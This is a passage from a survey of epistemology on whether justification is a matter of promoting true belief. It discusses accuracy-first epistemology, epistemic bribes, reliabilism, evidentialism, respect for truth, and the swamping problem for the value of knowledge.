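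The example shows that a short list of propositions can mislead, but it doesn't show that every logical compound should count equally. Joyce and Weatherson admit that some meteorologists score forecasts day by day, and that Greaves's argument still works against anyone who measures accuracy this way. It would also work against veritists who, like Goldman and Alston, value only interesting or important truths. Someone could reasonably care more about where each child is than about whether an odd number of them are outside. If she gave the compounds little enough weight, taking the bribe would again improve her overall accuracy score.

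Their result covers only bribes that require someone to become certain of a completely specific falsehood, and Joyce and Weatherson say that smaller bribes may still work. Suppose Ankita knows that one proposition has a chance of 0.9 and another has a chance of 0.5, and her credences match. If she raises her credence in the first to 0.91, the chance of the second will become 1, and she can raise her credence in it to 1 as well. Even averaged over every proposition she can build from these two, her expected penalty falls from about 0.148 to 0.045. Joyce and Weatherson don't offer a full reply, but they suggest that it may be impossible to accept such a bribe, and that the intuition against accepting it is weaker than in Emily's case.

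Imps itself contains a smaller bribe that pays. Suppose Emily again has a credence of x in the child on the grass and 1 − x/2 in each of the others, and treats the children as independent. Her expected sum over the 2,048 descriptions is then

1 − [1 − 2(1 − x)²] × [(1 + (1 − x)²)/2]¹⁰.

This gives 1,023/1,024 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 0, in agreement with Joyce and Weatherson. But at x = 0.4 it gives about 0.994, slightly lower than the 0.999 for trusting her eyes. The gain is tiny, but someone who cared only about accuracy would have to take it and believe that the child in front of her probably wasn't there. Counting every proposition rules out the outrageous bribe but doesn't explain why Emily should believe what she sees. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, add that for any measure of accuracy, someone could design a case in which taking a bribe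 maximizes accuracy.

### Fitting the world and changing it

Konek and Levinstein instead separate the accuracy of a state of belief from the results of adopting it. They start from a story by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man picks up margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then records the margarine as butter, the mistake is in the notes. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Actions succeed by making the world match our desires, whereas beliefs succeed by matching the world.

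A belief therefore gets no credit for making itself true. If God believes that there is light when there isn't any, the belief is inaccurate, even if it causes light to appear a moment later. Konek and Levinstein conclude that we should judge a state of belief by how well it fits the world as it is. We can judge the act of getting into that state by its results, like any other act.

Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. She is certain that there is no child on the grass and that the other ten will come out, for a penalty of 1. She can see that another state, with a credence of 1 in all eleven propositions, fits her situation perfectly. Moving to that state would change what the children do, so she couldn't keep its perfect score. But Konek and Levinstein hold that someone is epistemically irrational if she ought to regard another state as more accurate than her own, even if she couldn't benefit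 from switching. If Emily trusts her eyes, no other state looks more accurate to her, because each summerhouse child then has a 0.5 chance of coming out, which matches her credence.

If accuracy is all Emily wants, taking the bribe is still the best thing for her to *do*, but Konek and Levinstein regard this as a matter of practical rationality. Building a particle collider or reading your sister's diary might also make your credences more accurate, but leaving the diary alone doesn't make you an irrational believer. They see no reason to treat the act of adopting a credence differently.

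The same test gives sensible results for Alice. If her credence in being promoted is 0.8, the chance is 0.2, so she should think a credence of 0.2 is more accurate than her own. Only a credence of 0.5 avoids this problem. In Bob's case every credence passes, because his chance of success equals whatever credence he has.

These verdicts require an extra assumption. If Emily is certain that the grass is empty and that the other ten will come out, then by her own credences her score is perfect and no other state could be better. Konek and Levinstein therefore require her to estimate accuracy from the chances she knows about, not from credences that conflict with them. They defend this requirement on grounds of accuracy, because every hypothesis about the chances that fits her evidence implies that the revised estimate will be closer to the truth. But they concede that it doesn't hold in general,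 since the imps could reward people for having false opinions about the chances themselves. The requirement also makes the verdicts depend heavily on Emily's evidence about the child. Meacham's complaint that evidence enters accuracy-first theories through the choice of decision rule seems to apply here too.

Another drawback is that rational people will sometimes knowingly end up less accurate than they could have been. Emily accepts an expected penalty of 2.5 when she could have had 1. Konek and Levinstein compare this to choosing a birthday present. You could buy your partner socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. The present would then match her wishes very well, probably better than if you had paid attention to what she wants. It is still a bad way to choose presents, because the present is supposed to fit the person. The comparison is persuasive up to a point, but accepting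 it means giving up the simple idea that more accuracy is always better.

The theory also recommends no credence in a proposition like Caie's. Suppose Alice's boss is certain to promote her if her credence that he will is below 0.5, and certain not to otherwise. If her credence is below 0.5, she ought to think that a credence of 1 would be more accurate, and if it is 0.5 or higher, she ought to think that 0 would be. Every credence is therefore irrational. Konek and Levinstein accept this. They describe a similar case about action, in which a machine reads your preferences and makes whichever button you prefer pay less than the other. They blame such cases on a cruel world, not on the theory of rationality. Caie's own answer at least identifies a best response, though an incoherent one.

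### What do the accuracy theorems measure?

Carr thinks these cases reveal a problem in the foundations of the programme. In her main example, the yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your credence in success, as in Bob's case. Suppose your earlier credence in success, conditional on being told this, was 0.5. Conditionalization then requires a credence of 0.5 now. But that credence is sure to receive a penalty of 0.25, while a credence of 0 or 1 is sure to receive none. Evidential and causal decision theory therefore both recommend being certain of either success or failure, which conflicts with conditionalization.

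Greaves and Wallace proved that conditionalizing maximises expected accuracy, but Carr argues that they did not use "expected accuracy" as decision theorists would. For someone with a credence of 0.5 in success, their calculation gives equal weight to success and failure. A credence of 1 therefore has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is worse than the 0.25 she expects from her present credence. But she knows that if she had a credence of 1, she would succeed and her penalty would be 0. The calculation includes the possibility that she is certain of success and fails, which the teacher has told her can't happen.

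Ordinarily, if you know the value of something, your expectation of it should equal that value. So 0.5 can't be the penalty she expects if she becomes certain. Carr argues that it measures how close a set of numbers is to the truth in various possible situations, including those in which nobody has those numbers as credences. Dominance in the accuracy arguments works the same way, which is why credences can dominate Caie's pair and still be worse to have.

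Carr gives several reasons for thinking that the cautious answer of 0.5 is still reasonable. You might know from experience, or from a neuroscientist, that you stay uncertain in such situations. The teacher's information is also perfectly balanced between success and failure. And it would be odd for the same evidence to support certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between. The last two points seem especially strong, and they count against Greaves's view that Bob should be certain.

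Defenders of the programme therefore have to choose between two options. The first is to judge credences by how accurate a person would be if she had them. This fits the idea that rational belief aims at the truth, but it means giving up conditionalization, and even coherence, in some cases. Caie chooses this option, and so does Greaves, with qualifications. The second is to keep the unusual versions of expected accuracy and dominance, and the rules derived from them. Defenders who do this can no longer say that we should follow those rules because doing so brings us closer to the truth, since a person can sometimes be certain that it won't.

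Credences about your own credences raise further problems for both options. If we judge credences by how accurate you would be if you had them, you should always be certain what your own credences are, because you can be right about them without losing accuracy elsewhere. Yet psychologists might give you good evidence that your introspection is unreliable. The unusual versions leave room for such doubts, but they allow too much, because someone could be certain that it will rain and certain that she doesn't believe it will, and still expect her credences to be the most accurate ones available.

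Carr prefers to keep the rules and look for a new justification. She doesn't think it is enough to separate states from acts, a reply Joyce had also made. With Caie's proposition, one can approve of the act and criticise the incoherent state that results. But if you become certain that you will manage the handstand, the resulting state is coherent and matches the chance. One can then criticise you only for violating conditionalization to get there, and that violation would make you most accurate. Konek and Levinstein's verdict on Bob confirms the difficulty. Since every credence passes their test, he could go from 0.5 to certainty without learning anything new, and they would find no fault in his final credence.

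They can answer Carr's question of why it should matter how well a set of credences fits a world in which nobody holds them. Emily can compare her credences with a better description of the garden, just as someone can check a faulty map against the land even if nobody has drawn a better one. This explains what is wrong with her state after she takes the bribe. But the explanation relies on the idea that beliefs should fit the world, which people who think we should simply follow our evidence already accept, and not on the idea that rational believers promote accuracy.

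## If later effects do not count, is the theory still consequentialist, and what could replace it?

Konek and Levinstein judge Emily's credences by how well they fit the garden and ignore how the credences affect it. Most of the theories discussed so far leave out similar effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a theory "restricted consequentialism" if it explains justification by a link to final epistemic value but counts only some of the consequences. The most restricted theory of this kind counts only the value in the belief itself and none of the belief's effects.

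A clear example is Isaac Levi's 1967 theory of when a scientist should accept a hypothesis. Levi values both truth and informativeness ("Ann will win" tells you more than "Ann or Bob will win"). Suppose one hypothesis is more probable and more informative than its rival, but accepting the rival would get the scientist onto a project that leads to far more discoveries. Levi's theory still favours the first hypothesis, because it evaluates only the acceptance itself, not its later effects.

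The earlier theories differ a good deal in what they count:

| Theory | What it judges | What it counts | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple veritist theory | A belief | Truth and error in the belief and in everything it causes | Nothing |
| Foley's theory of rational belief | A belief | Whether it serves the goal of believing truths now | Truths gained later |
| Accuracy-first epistemology (usual form) | A set of credences | How close the set is to the truth | What happens because someone has those credences |
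| Process reliabilism | A type of process | The share of truths among its immediate results | Whatever those results lead to |
| Andow's theory of rules | A set of rules | All the epistemic value that comes of making them second nature | Nothing |
| Goldman's theory of social practices | A practice, such as a legal system | The accuracy of the beliefs it leads to | Little or nothing |

The two theories of belief that count every effect are also the ones on which people should accept the grant or obey the Worse Fairy. Goldman's theory also counts nearly every effect, but it evaluates social practices rather than beliefs, and hardly anyone objects to trade-offs there.

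### Must a consequentialist count everything?

S. H. Klausen argued in 2009 that restricted theories aren't really consequentialist, and several moral philosophers hold the same about restricted theories in ethics. These theories fail to meet what Littlejohn calls the Totalizing Thesis, the requirement that what is right depends on the total value each option would realise. The dispute is substantive because consequentialism is attractive for the idea that it is irrational to prefer a lesser good to a greater one, and that idea gives no reason to stop counting after the first effect.

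In *Reliabilism without Epistemic Consequentialism*, Sylvan gives an ethical example in which someone enjoys pressing a pretty red button, which predictably leads to nuclear war. No consequentialist would approve of pressing it on the grounds that the only immediate result was enjoyable. Rule utilitarians also offer no precedent for the reliabilist's restriction to immediate results.

Sylvan argues that ethical egoism is not a precedent for ignoring some consequences. The egoist cares only about what is good for herself, but she still considers all the effects of her act, near and far, and asks how good they are for her. A veritist could imitate her by assigning no value to truths that arrive later or indirectly. However, it is hard to see why a true belief should be worth nothing just because another belief led to it.

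Critics of reliabilism argue that consequentialists condone bad trade-offs and that reliabilists, being consequentialists, must condone them too. Dunn and Ahlstrom-Vij reply that this argument uses "consequentialist" in two senses. In the first, a theory is consequentialist if it has no side-constraints. Such theories do condone bad trade-offs, but reliabilism isn't one of them, because it bans guessing. In the second, a theory is consequentialist if it makes rightness depend only on how good some or all of the consequences are. Reliabilism fits this definition, but so do theories that refuse the trade-offs.

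This answers the argument as they state it, although Berker's case about primes is a direct objection to reliabilism, whatever the theory is called. Sylvan thinks the second definition is too loose, because moral philosophers normally treat a side-constraint as enough to make a theory non-consequentialist. In *Are There Any Epistemic Consequentialists?*, Tsung-Hsing Ho objects to the comparison with rule utilitarianism, because rule utilitarianism at least counts the indirect effects that people can foresee, and the scientist can easily foresee her discoveries.

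Dunn and Ahlstrom-Vij later accepted much of this, arguing that anyone drawn to reliabilism by the value of truth should give up its constraints. Whether or not a restricted theory counts as consequentialist, its defenders need a reason for the restriction other than the value of truth.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Ho argues that few epistemologists were ever consequentialists in the strict sense, on which leading to truth is both necessary and sufficient for justification. He blames the sufficiency claim for the problem in Berker's cases. The scientist's faith and the man's habit of rejecting primes both lead to many truths, which on the strict view is enough to justify them. Those he calls epistemic instrumentalists hold only that leading to truth is necessary, and they also think justification is worth having for its own sake.

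One of his examples is Alvin Plantinga, who requires that a belief be likely to be true and that it come from properly working faculties, in a suitable environment, under a "design plan" aimed at truth. Plantinga compares a properly working faculty to a car's thermostat, which should open when the coolant reaches 200°F. Unlike the thermostat, which responds to the temperature, the man gives an answer that never depends on the number. Plantinga can therefore reject the man's belief even if the habit is right more often than the thermostat.

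Goldman is a harder case for Ho because he openly compared his theory with rule consequentialism. Ho points to Goldman's requirement that processes be content-neutral. This requirement excludes the process of believing whatever an infallible Pope asserts, and someone who cared only about truth would have no reason to exclude it. Ho is less sure about BonJour, who wrote that justification has "only an instrumental value".

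*Are There Any Epistemic Consequentialists?* describes the practice of many epistemologists well, but an extra condition needs a reason just as a restriction does. If proper function matters only because it leads to truth, it is hard to see why other routes to truth shouldn't do as well. Ho replies that proper function also involves a causal link between a faculty and the facts. That explains how the condition differs from reliability, but not why someone who wants the truth should care about the difference.

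### Aiming at truth without promoting it

Berker uses "teleology" as another name for consequentialism, but some philosophers use it for a broader family of views. A teleological theory explains what people should believe in terms of some good or aim, such as truth, but it need not hold that they should bring about as much of it as possible.

Wedgwood, in *Epistemic Teleology*, grounds the norms of belief in the value of believing what is true. On his view, one state of belief is more rational than another if its expected inaccuracy is lower. He calls this view teleological rather than consequentialist because the total consequences of a state don't determine whether it is rational. His standard resembles the one used in accuracy-first epistemology, so he mainly offers its defenders a different way to describe their project, as evaluating beliefs in light of a value without trying to promote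 it.

Littlejohn rejects promotion more thoroughly. He describes a Promotion Thesis, accepted by consequentialists, which says that any option at least as valuable as an acceptable one must also be acceptable. This is plausible for sums of money. But Jane, the chess master, had two equally valuable options, so the thesis implies that if she may believe she will recover, she may also believe she won't. Littlejohn thinks that knowledge is the basic epistemic good and that this good is prior to the right, but he denies that a belief's rational standing depends on how it ranks against other options. He argues that replacing truth with another good won't save consequentialists, because they can't explain why any such good should be promoted.

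Sylvan cites T. M. Scanlon's view that friendship, art and persons call first of all for respect or appreciation. Someone who drops an old friend to gain two new ones hasn't understood what is valuable about friendship. If true belief is a good of this kind, a person can value it without wanting to maximise it.

In the MIT doctoral thesis *The true, the good and the justified*, Gélineau (2025) makes the more radical proposal that "epistemic value" is a placeholder for whatever epistemic norms are directed at, and not a kind of value at all. The number on the 323rd line of an old phone book isn't worth knowing, and Gélineau doubts that it has even a tiny value that more useful truths outweigh. If every truth had some value, an immortal being with unlimited mental powers and no practical concerns ought to find out how many grains of sand there are on every beach, but Gélineau sees little to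 envy in such a life.

Calling truth good "from the epistemic point of view" doesn't help, because inflicting pain is good from a sadist's point of view, and that gives nobody a reason to value it. Gélineau also argues that if true beliefs had value in the ordinary sense, beliefs about important matters would have more of it and could be easier to justify, which nobody who defends a teleological theory accepts. But Gélineau notes that this argument depends on importance adding much more to the value of being right (R) than to the badness of being wrong (W). The threshold for belief is W/(R + W). With W = 3, raising R from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.6, but if importance doubles both R and W, the threshold is still 6/8 = 0.75. A veritist who thinks that important questions raise both stakes in the same proportion can therefore resist the argument.

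If epistemic value is only a placeholder, it doesn't follow that it can be added up or that more of it is better. Teleologists can then judge each belief only by whether someone formed it in a way likely to make it true. Gélineau gives a similar answer to Jane Friedman, who argued that norms directed at a goal would require us to achieve as much of it as we could. Suppose you look for your water bottle and see it on your desk. You could also learn that there is a highlighter in the jar and a coffee cup by the bottle. On Friedman's argument, teleological norms would permit only the strongest conclusion you could come to know, yet there is nothing wrong with learning where the bottle is and stopping there.

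But an aim can lead to trade-offs even if nobody thinks it valuable. A chess player can try for checkmate without believing that checkmates make the world better, and she will still sacrifice a rook to get one. Gélineau shows that a teleologist may judge each belief separately, but not why she should. The thesis's account of teleology concerns only the structure of epistemic norms, so it also leaves open why anyone should obey them. The last chapter explains some of these norms by the value of truth and others by the good functioning of the mechanisms that form and revise beliefs. The second explanation resembles Plantinga's condition.

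### Reliabilism on another foundation

Sylvan thinks reliabilists can make a similar move. He borrows the moral philosopher Shelly Kagan's distinction between theories of which factors matter and theories of why they matter. Two people can agree that breaking a promise counts against an act, even if one thinks so because keeping promises makes people happier and the other because breaking them shows disrespect. Consequentialism is a theory of why factors matter, but reliabilism can be just the claim that reliability matters to justification, for whatever reason.

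The history of reliabilism gives this some support. Before 1979, David Armstrong, Fred Dretske, Goldman and others used reliability to explain knowledge. They wanted to explain why a belief that is true by accident isn't knowledge, and they didn't need a theory of what people ought to believe to do so. Similarly, a causal theory of seeing explains what it is to see a tree without implying that seeing trees is good.

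Sylvan also finds features of Goldman's 1979 theory that a consequentialist wouldn't expect. One is its treatment of defeat, in which something undermines a belief that would otherwise be justified. In Goldman's theory, a reliably formed belief isn't justified if another reliable process available to the believer would have led to a different attitude. Suppose you remember that a shop opens on Mondays, but an equally reliable process, thinking over what its owner told you, would have left you undecided. Consequentialism permits either of two equally good options, but in Goldman's theory you wouldn't be justified in believing that the shop opens on Mondays.

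Another is that a conclusion inherits the faults of its premises, as with the guessed number of coats. Consequentialists reason in the opposite direction about actions, because they think a good enough end can make otherwise objectionable means right.

Sylvan then argues that reliabilists *should* give up consequentialism, because two well-known cases require conditions on justification that it can't support. In the first, from BonJour, a clairvoyant forms true beliefs by a reliable power that she has no reason to think she has. Many philosophers think her beliefs are unjustified. In the second, an evil demon gives someone experiences just like ours, so that she reasons as well as we do but is nearly always wrong. Her beliefs still seem justified. Reliabilists can accommodate these judgments by requiring that a process also appear reliable to the believer, or by measuring its reliability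 in the actual world rather than the demon's. But if only true belief matters, the clairvoyant is doing well and the demon's victim badly.

A consequentialist can reply that the victim does what is right given her information. Sylvan accepts this reply, but he thinks it doesn't explain why being rational makes the victim epistemically better off. Adding justified belief to the list of goods would make reliabilism circular, because a belief would then be justified if its process tended to produce, among other things, justified beliefs. These arguments will persuade only those who share the judgments about the two cases. Dunn and Ahlstrom-Vij, who were willing to call the man with the primes justified, might well reject those judgments.

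### Evidence as the basic norm

Richard Feldman and Earl Conee proposed evidentialism in 1985 as a rival to reliabilism. On this view, believing something is justified if and only if the believer's total evidence supports it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Conee explained this requirement in 1992 by appealing to the goal of true belief, and Feldman in 2000 by appealing to the goal of reasonable belief. Feldman had already excluded the effects of a belief from its justification. An evidentialist could go further, dropping these goals and treating the requirement as basic, just as some moral philosophers think we should keep promises whether or not it does any good.

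Evidentialism easily gives the expected verdicts. The scientist's evidence counts against God's existence, and a grant would not change that. Emily can see the child, so her evidence supports believing the child is there. The man who rejects primes has no evidence that 7 isn't prime.

In *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality*, Thomas Kelly (2003) gave an influential argument that evidence has this authority by itself. He argued against the view that being epistemically rational means pursuing one's own epistemic goals effectively. Suppose you don't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, but you come across strong evidence that he was. You then have a strong reason to believe it, although the belief serves none of your goals. The same is true when you would rather not know something. If a friend tells you how a film ends before you have seen it, you can't reasonably reject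 her testimony just because you hoped to be surprised.

Appealing to a general goal of believing truths and avoiding errors is a weak answer, because people's curiosity is selective and someone who lacked that goal would still be unreasonable to ignore the evidence about Russell. Côté-Bouchard's *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism* distinguishes what epistemic norms require from why we have reason to obey them, and the better answer relies on this distinction. Kelly's cases are hard for anyone who thinks the norms get their authority from our own goals. On that view, evidence about Russell's handedness bears on what is rational to believe but gives an uninterested person no reason to believe it, much as a rule of etiquette can apply to people who have no reason to follow it. The cases are less trouble for a veritist who treats truth as a standard for every belief, whatever the believer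 wants. Kelly's argument therefore supports evidentialism against one kind of rival but doesn't explain where the authority of evidence comes from.

Gélineau thinks there is "an air of fetishism" in saying, without explanation, that we should follow our evidence. We seem to care about evidence because we care about truth. Evidentialists can reply that evidence for a proposition is whatever indicates that it is true, so anyone who asks whether it is true has to look at the evidence. This connects justification with truth and explains why the comfort a belief brings is not evidence for it. But it doesn't imply that people who follow their evidence will mostly be right, and the demon's victim is mostly wrong despite following it.

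The debate about conditionalization raises a further difficulty. Defenders and critics of the rule both argue about whether it maximises expected accuracy. If following the evidence were basic, it would be odd for a result about accuracy to count against a rule for responding to evidence. An evidentialist could reply that such results only help us find out what our evidence supports, but this gives accuracy a larger role than a basic norm seems to need.

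The norm also has to be the right strength. Mark Nelson argues that any piece of evidence supports infinitely many propositions, so nobody could have a duty to believe them all. Eder (2020), in *No commitment to the truth*, argues that epistemic teleology supports only a permission to believe what the evidence supports. An evidentialist can similarly avoid Nelson's problem by forbidding beliefs that go beyond the evidence without requiring every belief the evidence supports. That would also explain why it is fine to notice only the water bottle.

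### Respect for the truth

Sylvan's alternative keeps truth as the basic value but holds that we should respect truth rather than promote it. In a draft chapter, *From Teleology to Rationality's Insignificance (and Back)*, he argues that if epistemic norms are right only because following them promotes epistemic value, or is objectively likely to, then being rational has no robust importance. The demon's victim, for example, reasons carefully but gains hardly any truths, so on that view it is hard to say what her reasoning was good for.

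Sylvan starts from a norm of truth, on which it is correct to believe something if and only if it is true. A lucky guess conforms to this norm, but only by accident. He compares it to Kant's shopkeeper, who treats his customers honestly because it is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but his motive would have led him to cheat if cheating had been profitable. Sylvan sketches a theory on which knowledge is conformity to the norm of truth out of respect for it. This respect needn't involve reflection. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn respects the humanity of Jim, who is escaping from slavery, without having a theory about it.

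Sylvan combines this with an idea from Thomas Hurka. If something is good for its own sake, then valuing it properly is also good for its own sake, though this second goodness derives from the first. Love of truth is an example. *Are There Any Epistemic Consequentialists?* reports that Sylvan counts justified belief as another, because it manifests respect for truth. The justified beliefs of the demon's victim therefore have epistemic worth even when they are false.

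This view explains more about evidence than evidentialism does. People who respect the truth about a question let the evidence settle it, because evidence consists of signs of truth. The scientist who comes to believe in God to get the grant treats the question of God's existence as a means to answering other questions. But she might reply that she respects truth more than anyone, since she is willing to be wrong about one thing to be right about many. Respect for persons forbids sacrificing one person for five because each has a claim on us, but Piller pointed out that propositions have no such claims.

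Sylvan could appeal to the norm of truth, which applies to one belief at a time. A false belief in God is incorrect even if it leads to a thousand discoveries in physics. This seems a good answer, but it relies more on the form of the norm than on the idea of respect. A consequentialist will ask why we should accept a norm about each belief rather than one about the total, and Sylvan may have to say that this is simply what it is for a belief to be correct.

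## Is truth the only thing that makes a belief epistemically good?

Sylvan thinks people should respect the truth and consequentialists think they should promote it, but both start from the idea that true belief is valuable. Veritists add that nothing else is good for its own sake from the epistemic point of view. Many philosophers reject that claim, and recognizing other epistemic goods might also seem to avoid the trade-offs.

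The main argument for veritism is that it explains many epistemic norms with a single value. Epistemologists tell people to follow their evidence, use reliable methods and keep their credences coherent, and a veritist can justify all three by saying that they help people to be accurate.

The link with truth may also explain what makes a standard epistemic. Being comforting, polite or loyal doesn't make a belief justified. Sosa (2021), in *On Veritism. Pritchard's Defense*, quotes Duncan Pritchard's argument that justification belongs to epistemology because justified beliefs tend to be true. The argument applies even to a justified belief that happens to be false. Pritchard compares the role of truth in epistemology to that of beauty in judging art.

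A veritist doesn't have to think that true beliefs make the world better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, Sosa compares assessing beliefs to assessing coffee-making. We judge beans and machines by whether they produce good coffee, although nobody thinks that good coffee is valuable for its own sake.

### Phone books and grains of sand

Alston complained that if collecting truths were our only goal, we could do no better than memorise telephone directories. One reply is that every truth has some value and that learning a directory is a mistake only because there are better ways to spend the time. Similarly, helping the poor is good even when you ought to be saving a drowning child instead.

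Michael DePaul's version of the objection avoids this reply by holding the number of truths fixed. He compares believing a well-established scientific theory and the evidence for it with holding an equal number of justified true beliefs about simple sums and whatever is passing through your mind. Most people would say the first set of beliefs is epistemically better, but a veritist who counts true beliefs has to rate the two sets equally good.

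Goldman and Alston limited the goal to interesting or important truths because of such examples. Susan Haack pointed out that this turns one goal into two, truth and interest, which can conflict because dull truths are so much easier to get. A veritist can answer that interest only determines which questions to ask, and that how well someone has answered them depends on truth alone. A falsehood would then get no credit for being interesting. This seems a fair defence, although the theory now needs an account of which questions matter, which can't be derived from truth.

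Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, objects to measuring truth by counting truths. He imagines an inquirer choosing between two doors. Behind one is the distance between two grains of sand, and behind the other is the fact that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. She would choose the fact about stars, and philosophers usually conclude that she wants something besides truth. But suppose the doors hid "Affan has a daughter" and "Affan has a daughter and a son". She would again prefer the second, simply because it contains more truth.

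The sentence about stars also contains several truths, including that stars form and that they form from clouds of hydrogen. Grammar is a poor guide to how many truths a sentence contains. Bertrand Russell observed that "Socrates is dead" combines two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he isn't alive now. Treanor compares counting truths by the sentence to measuring whisky by the mouthful. Unless DePaul can show that his two sets contain the same *amount* of truth, the preference for the scientific one doesn't count against veritism.

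This shifts the burden of proof, but it doesn't give the veritist a measure that gets the right results. One natural measure is how many possibilities a truth rules out. On that measure, a statement of the distance between two grains of sand to a millionth of a millimetre might well contain more truth than a general statement about stars. Treanor later became less optimistic. In *Perspectivalism About Knowledge and Error*, he still traces the objection to a mistaken picture of quantity, but concludes that the objection survives once we correct the picture.

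The point about counting also affects the arithmetic of trade-offs, which has so far given every true belief the same value, R. The man with the daisy gained 14 true beliefs about his own mind, but these overlap so heavily that together they may contain little more truth than one or two of them. If so, his trade would no longer be a net gain. The scientist's discoveries would probably count for more, so a better measure of truth would strengthen the case for taking the grant.

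### What does a good source add?

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates observes that a true belief about the road to Larissa will get you there just as well as knowledge will, which raises the question of why knowledge is better. Linda Zagzebski sharpened the question by pointing out that a good cup of coffee from a reliable machine is no better than an equally good cup from a machine that usually makes terrible coffee. Likewise, if reliability matters only because it leads to truth, a true belief should be no better for having come from a reliable source.

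Pritchard, in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, discusses this as the swamping problem for Goldman's reliabilism, so called because the value of having the truth seems to swamp the value of having reached it reliably. The problem extends to every theory on which justification is good only as a means to truth, and so to veritism generally. Kvanvig, in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, traces it to the fact that values aren't always additive. Justification and true belief may both be good, but having both may be no better than having true belief alone.

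A veritist can accept the conclusion. A café owner has good reason to buy a reliable coffee machine, even though its reliability won't improve the taste of any particular cup. People likewise have reason to prefer reliable methods of forming beliefs, because they choose their methods without knowing in advance which beliefs will be true. On this view, reliability is a virtue of the method and adds no value to the individual belief. The drawback is that knowledge is then no better, epistemically, than a lucky guess.

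Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis argue that the reasoning behind the problem must be faulty because it proves too much. If a means adds no value once you have the end, then by the same reasoning it should add none once you have definitely missed the end. Justification would then add no value to any belief, true or false. A veritist who places the value of reliability in the method could accept that conclusion, but everyone else has a good reason to doubt the original principle.

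In a further reply in 2009, Goldman and Erik Olsson argued that someone who found the road by a reliable method will probably still have that method at the next junction, so her present belief comes with a better chance of true beliefs later. But as Berker notes, this works only if a belief or process can get value from its more distant effects. Reliabilists had denied that when they refused to count the scientist's discoveries in favor of the wishful thinking that led to them. They could say that justification depends on immediate results while the value of knowledge also depends on later ones, but would then need a reason to treat the two differently.

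Pritchard has suggested that a justified true belief usually comes with other true beliefs that support it. Sosa doubts this because some justified beliefs don't rest on any others, and because a brain in a vat could have a belief that is true by accident and supported by many justified but false beliefs about its surroundings.

Pritchard's other reply, which resembles Plato's own, appeals to benefits outside epistemology. Plato thought that knowledge is better tied down than mere true belief. If the road to Larissa first seems to lead the wrong way, a traveller who knows the route is less likely to lose confidence and turn back. This is a real advantage, but it may not be an epistemic one. The textbook chapter *Epistemic Value, Duty, and Virtue* reports Pritchard's distinction between epistemic value and "the value of the epistemic", which is the usefulness of truth, knowledge or understanding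 for our other purposes. Sosa points out that we can restate the problem in terms of epistemic value alone, and then the traveller's confidence doesn't help to solve it.

### An encyclopedia in the head

Sosa thinks that truth is the fundamental epistemic good but that promoting it isn't what makes other things epistemically good. He imagines that Big Brother brainwashes us into believing the entire *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and that every word of it is true. This would give us an enormous number of truths, many of them important, but Sosa finds it deplorable even from an epistemic point of view.

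A simple veritist might attribute this reaction to the brainwashing. If a harmless bolt of lightning had the same effect, many people would be delighted. She could add that the victims are poorly prepared for the future, since they can't tell why any entry is true or notice when one goes out of date. These replies have some force, but neither explains why believing an entry because someone implanted it seems a lesser achievement than working it out.

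Sosa explains this by treating judgments as attempts. An archer's shot can be successful, can be skilful, and can be successful *because* it is skilful. In any kind of attempt, success is better than failure, competence is better than incompetence, and success through competence is better than success through luck. A quiz show contestant only wants the right answer, so a lucky guess will do, whereas a doctor diagnosing cancer aims to get it right through her competence. Big Brother's victims believe the truth, but not because of their own competence.

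This also gives Sosa an answer to Zagzebski. Coffee is separate from the machine that made it, as a map is separate from the mapmaker. But judging is something a person does, so Sosa compares a judgment to the barista's performance, and the quality of a performance does depend on the skill used in it. He concludes that swamping is a problem for theories that treat beliefs as the products of processes, but not for his own.

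Sosa still calls himself a kind of veritist, because truth through competence is a kind of truth. This stretches veritism a good deal, since two people with exactly the same true beliefs can now differ in how well they have done. He also assesses each belief as an attempt at truth, rather than setting a total to be maximised. He says that an assassin's shot can be excellent as a shot and appalling as an act. By the same reasoning, the scientist's belief in God is a poor attempt at the truth about God, whatever it leads to. But a consequentialist will ask whether a poor attempt might sometimes be worth making, and this assessment doesn't answer that.

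### Knowledge and understanding

Other philosophers add to the list of things that are good for their own sake. Zagzebski holds that knowing something includes how the person came to believe it. If the person reached the truth through an intellectual virtue that is good in itself, their state is better than a true belief alone. Critics reply that a source can add value even if it isn't part of the state of knowing. For example, a dress that belonged to Princess Diana is worth more than a perfect replica, and people value it for its own sake, although the two dresses differ only in their history.

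Kvanvig doubts that knowledge is the right thing to add. Suppose someone reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and justified, but most philosophers deny that it is knowledge, because she was right by luck. Kvanvig argues that whatever condition rules out such luck adds no value, and that knowledge is therefore no better than some states that fall short of it. He thinks epistemologists should instead study understanding, which requires a person to grasp how her beliefs about a subject fit together. On his account, understanding, unlike knowledge, comes in degrees and is compatible with luck.

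A veritist might reply that understanding why bridges collapse consists in having many true beliefs about what depends on what. Kvanvig himself says that understanding a subject requires most of a person's beliefs about it to be true. Berit Brogaard similarly objects that Kvanvig compares understanding a whole subject with knowing a single fact. Knowing a whole subject also requires seeing how the facts fit together, so understanding it is no more valuable than knowing it.

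Catherine Elgin's examples are harder to reconcile with veritism. The ideal gas law describes a gas that doesn't exist, yet it has greatly improved our understanding of real gases. She concludes that understanding doesn't always consist of truths. But competent chemists believe only that real gases come close to obeying the law under certain conditions, which is true. Elgin's other examples, in which understanding grew as one false theory replaced another, fit veritism better if accuracy comes in degrees, because the later theory can be nearer the truth.

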